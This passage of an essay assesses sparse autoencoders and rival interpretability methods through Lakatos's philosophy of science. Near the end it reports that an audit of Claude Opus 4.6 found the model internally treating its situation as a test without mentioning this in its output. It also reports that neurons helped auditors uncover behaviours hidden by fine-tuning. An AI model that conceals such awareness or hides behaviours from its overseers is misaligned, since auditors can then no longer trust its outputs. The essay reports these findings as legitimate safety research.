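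The claim that no auxiliary assumption explains the floor is the hardest to establish. Every repair so far leaves a substantial error, which supports the claim by elimination. However, researchers have mostly tested repairs one at a time, and if the floor has several causes, no single repair would remove it. Testing the known auxiliary assumptions also can't rule out unknown ones. Chlorine's anomalous atomic weight similarly persisted through a century of better purification because chemical impurities weren't the cause.

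The argument needs all four claims, so moderate doubts about each add up. If, for illustration, each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be only about 24%. Even if all four are true, the argument would refute only the strong claim that nearly everything in an activation is a sparse sum of linear features, not the weaker claim that many features are linear.

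### The case for absorbing the error

One reason to think sparse dictionary learning can absorb the error is that the error keeps falling. Wider SAEs leave less error when trained for long enough, and they find recognisable concepts in what smaller SAEs left out. Another reason is that several repairs have led to predictions that came true, which is what Lakatos asked of a programme with unsolved anomalies. An SAE limited to sixty directions per token also explains about 80% of the variance in a space of thousands of dimensions, which is surprisingly good.

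A critic can accept all of this and reply that it concerns only the error from missing features, which sparse dictionary learning could always explain easily. The anomaly is the error that doesn't shrink as dictionaries get wider. A defender who extrapolates from the success of wider dictionaries to this remaining error is assuming what they need to show.

The critic can also question a success that defenders often cite, which is that many latents respond to something a person can name. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped* describes a study by Heap and colleagues (2025) in which SAEs, with a language model labelling their latents, seemed to work as well on randomly initialised models as on trained ones. A random model has learned nothing, so interpretable latents there must reflect patterns in the text or generous labelling. The post plausibly attributes them to the labelling. Either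 way, finding many interpretable latents is weaker evidence than it seems that SAEs recover what a trained model has learned.

The most serious objection is that endless adjustment makes the programme untestable. If a small dictionary leaves too much error, defenders can blame its width. If a wide one also leaves too much, they can blame the amount of data, then the encoder, then the shape of the features. Each explanation may be reasonable, but no one ever has to give up the idea that activations are sparse sums of features.

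This charge is partly right. The individual explanations can be tested. For example, scaling laws with and without a floor predict different errors for a Llama SAE with two million latents. Some explanations have already failed. But the list of possible explanations is endless, so no experiment can test the programme as a whole. Lakatos accepted that this was true of every research programme, including Newton's. He asked whether each new explanation predicts something, and the record in the table is good enough to reject the charge of pure evasion.

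A different and more worrying kind of adjustment removes the anomaly by expecting less of SAEs. In the discussion of Smith and colleagues' results, one participant described SAEs as closer to clustering algorithms than to a way of finding the directions a model really uses, and Marks agreed. This view may well be right, and both were open about what it gives up. If a dictionary is only a convenient set of clusters, an error of 20% is not an anomaly, and an error of 40% wouldn't be one either. Researchers who adopt this view keep using SAEs but stop defending the recovery premise, so they can't count the usefulness of SAEs as evidence that activations are sums of linear features.

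### Whether there is a better theory

By Lakatos's standard, a refutation also needs a better theory. Sharkey's candidate is *parameter decomposition*, which divides a network's weights instead of its activations. It treats all the weights as a single vector and writes that vector as a sum of components, each of which should carry out one mechanism, such as storing the fact that the sky is blue. Researchers should be able to remove that component without changing the output on text unrelated to the sky.

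Sharkey requires the components of a decomposition to add up to the original weights. The network should also need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A "feature" is then a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. This could solve several of the anomalies on his list, because the same theory would cover mechanisms that have several dimensions or extend over several layers.

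The components must add up exactly to the network's weights, but researchers can meet this requirement without understanding every component. Suppose a network has two weights, (6, 2), and researchers understand a component (4, 0). They can call the remaining (2, 2) a second component, and the sum is exact even though they don't know what the second component does. Sharkey's other requirements are meant to expose this by treating a decomposition as poor if a leftover component is very complicated or the network needs it on almost every input. What was missing variance is now in components that are too complicated, or needed on too many inputs, to explain.

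Moving the unexplained error into the weights could still be an improvement, because researchers have to measure an SAE's error again for every prompt, whereas a leftover set of weights is the same for all prompts and can be tested on new ones. But the explanation would still be approximate. When researchers remove the components that an input supposedly doesn't need, the output will usually change a little, and that change plays the same role as the increase in loss when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations.

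Adam Shai, commenting on Sharkey's post, doubted that parameter decomposition was a fundamentally different approach. He replaced "parameter decomposition" with "activation decomposition" in one of Sharkey's key passages and found that it still made sense. Sharkey replied that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm, and that some resemblance was to be expected because he had designed it to solve the old paradigm's anomalies. In June 2025 he said that the existing methods were not yet scalable or robust enough to show that they solved those anomalies in practice. At that point, parameter decomposition was a proposal for a better theory, without the confirmed predictions that Lakatos required.

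More recently, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has rejected the problem that SAEs were meant to solve. His informal research essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an old image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to the model's architecture and to weak tools. With ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in the model's size or training data, he finds that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers can study neurons directly, without a dictionary that approximates them.

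Work on language models gives the idea some support. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are sparse, that short descriptions can capture what they do, and that researchers can predict when they will be active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical safety tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model by fine-tuning.

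Neurons therefore have a similar weakness to SAEs, since trained classifiers usually beat both on the kind of task that disappointed Google DeepMind. But neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how active the neuron is, so an MLP layer's contribution is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions. Attention blocks also write to the residual stream, however, and MLP neurons don't describe those contributions. A sum over thousands of neurons is also a long explanation, and many of those neurons may have no clear role, as in the circuit for the capital of Texas.

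By Lakatos's standard, the neuron hypothesis could replace sparse dictionary learning only if it also explained the dictionary's successes and predicted something new about its failures. For example, it might predict that SAE latents in an MLP layer are mostly small groups of related neurons, and that the error is largest where many neurons are active at once. If researchers confirmed predictions like these, the hypothesis would start to explain the error as well as avoid it.

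Another alternative keeps the goal of reconstruction but drops the dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to turn the description back into an activation. The method doesn't assume that activations are sums of directions, so it could in principle describe curved or dense structure. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. However, training rewards only accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly require the descriptions to be faithful to what the model is doing.

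This method also has a reconstruction error, so researchers could give it and SAEs the same number of bits to describe each activation and compare what they leave out. If text descriptions consistently reconstructed the part that SAEs of every width miss, that part would have to contain structure that a sparse sum of directions describes badly. If both methods missed the same part, noise would become a more likely explanation.
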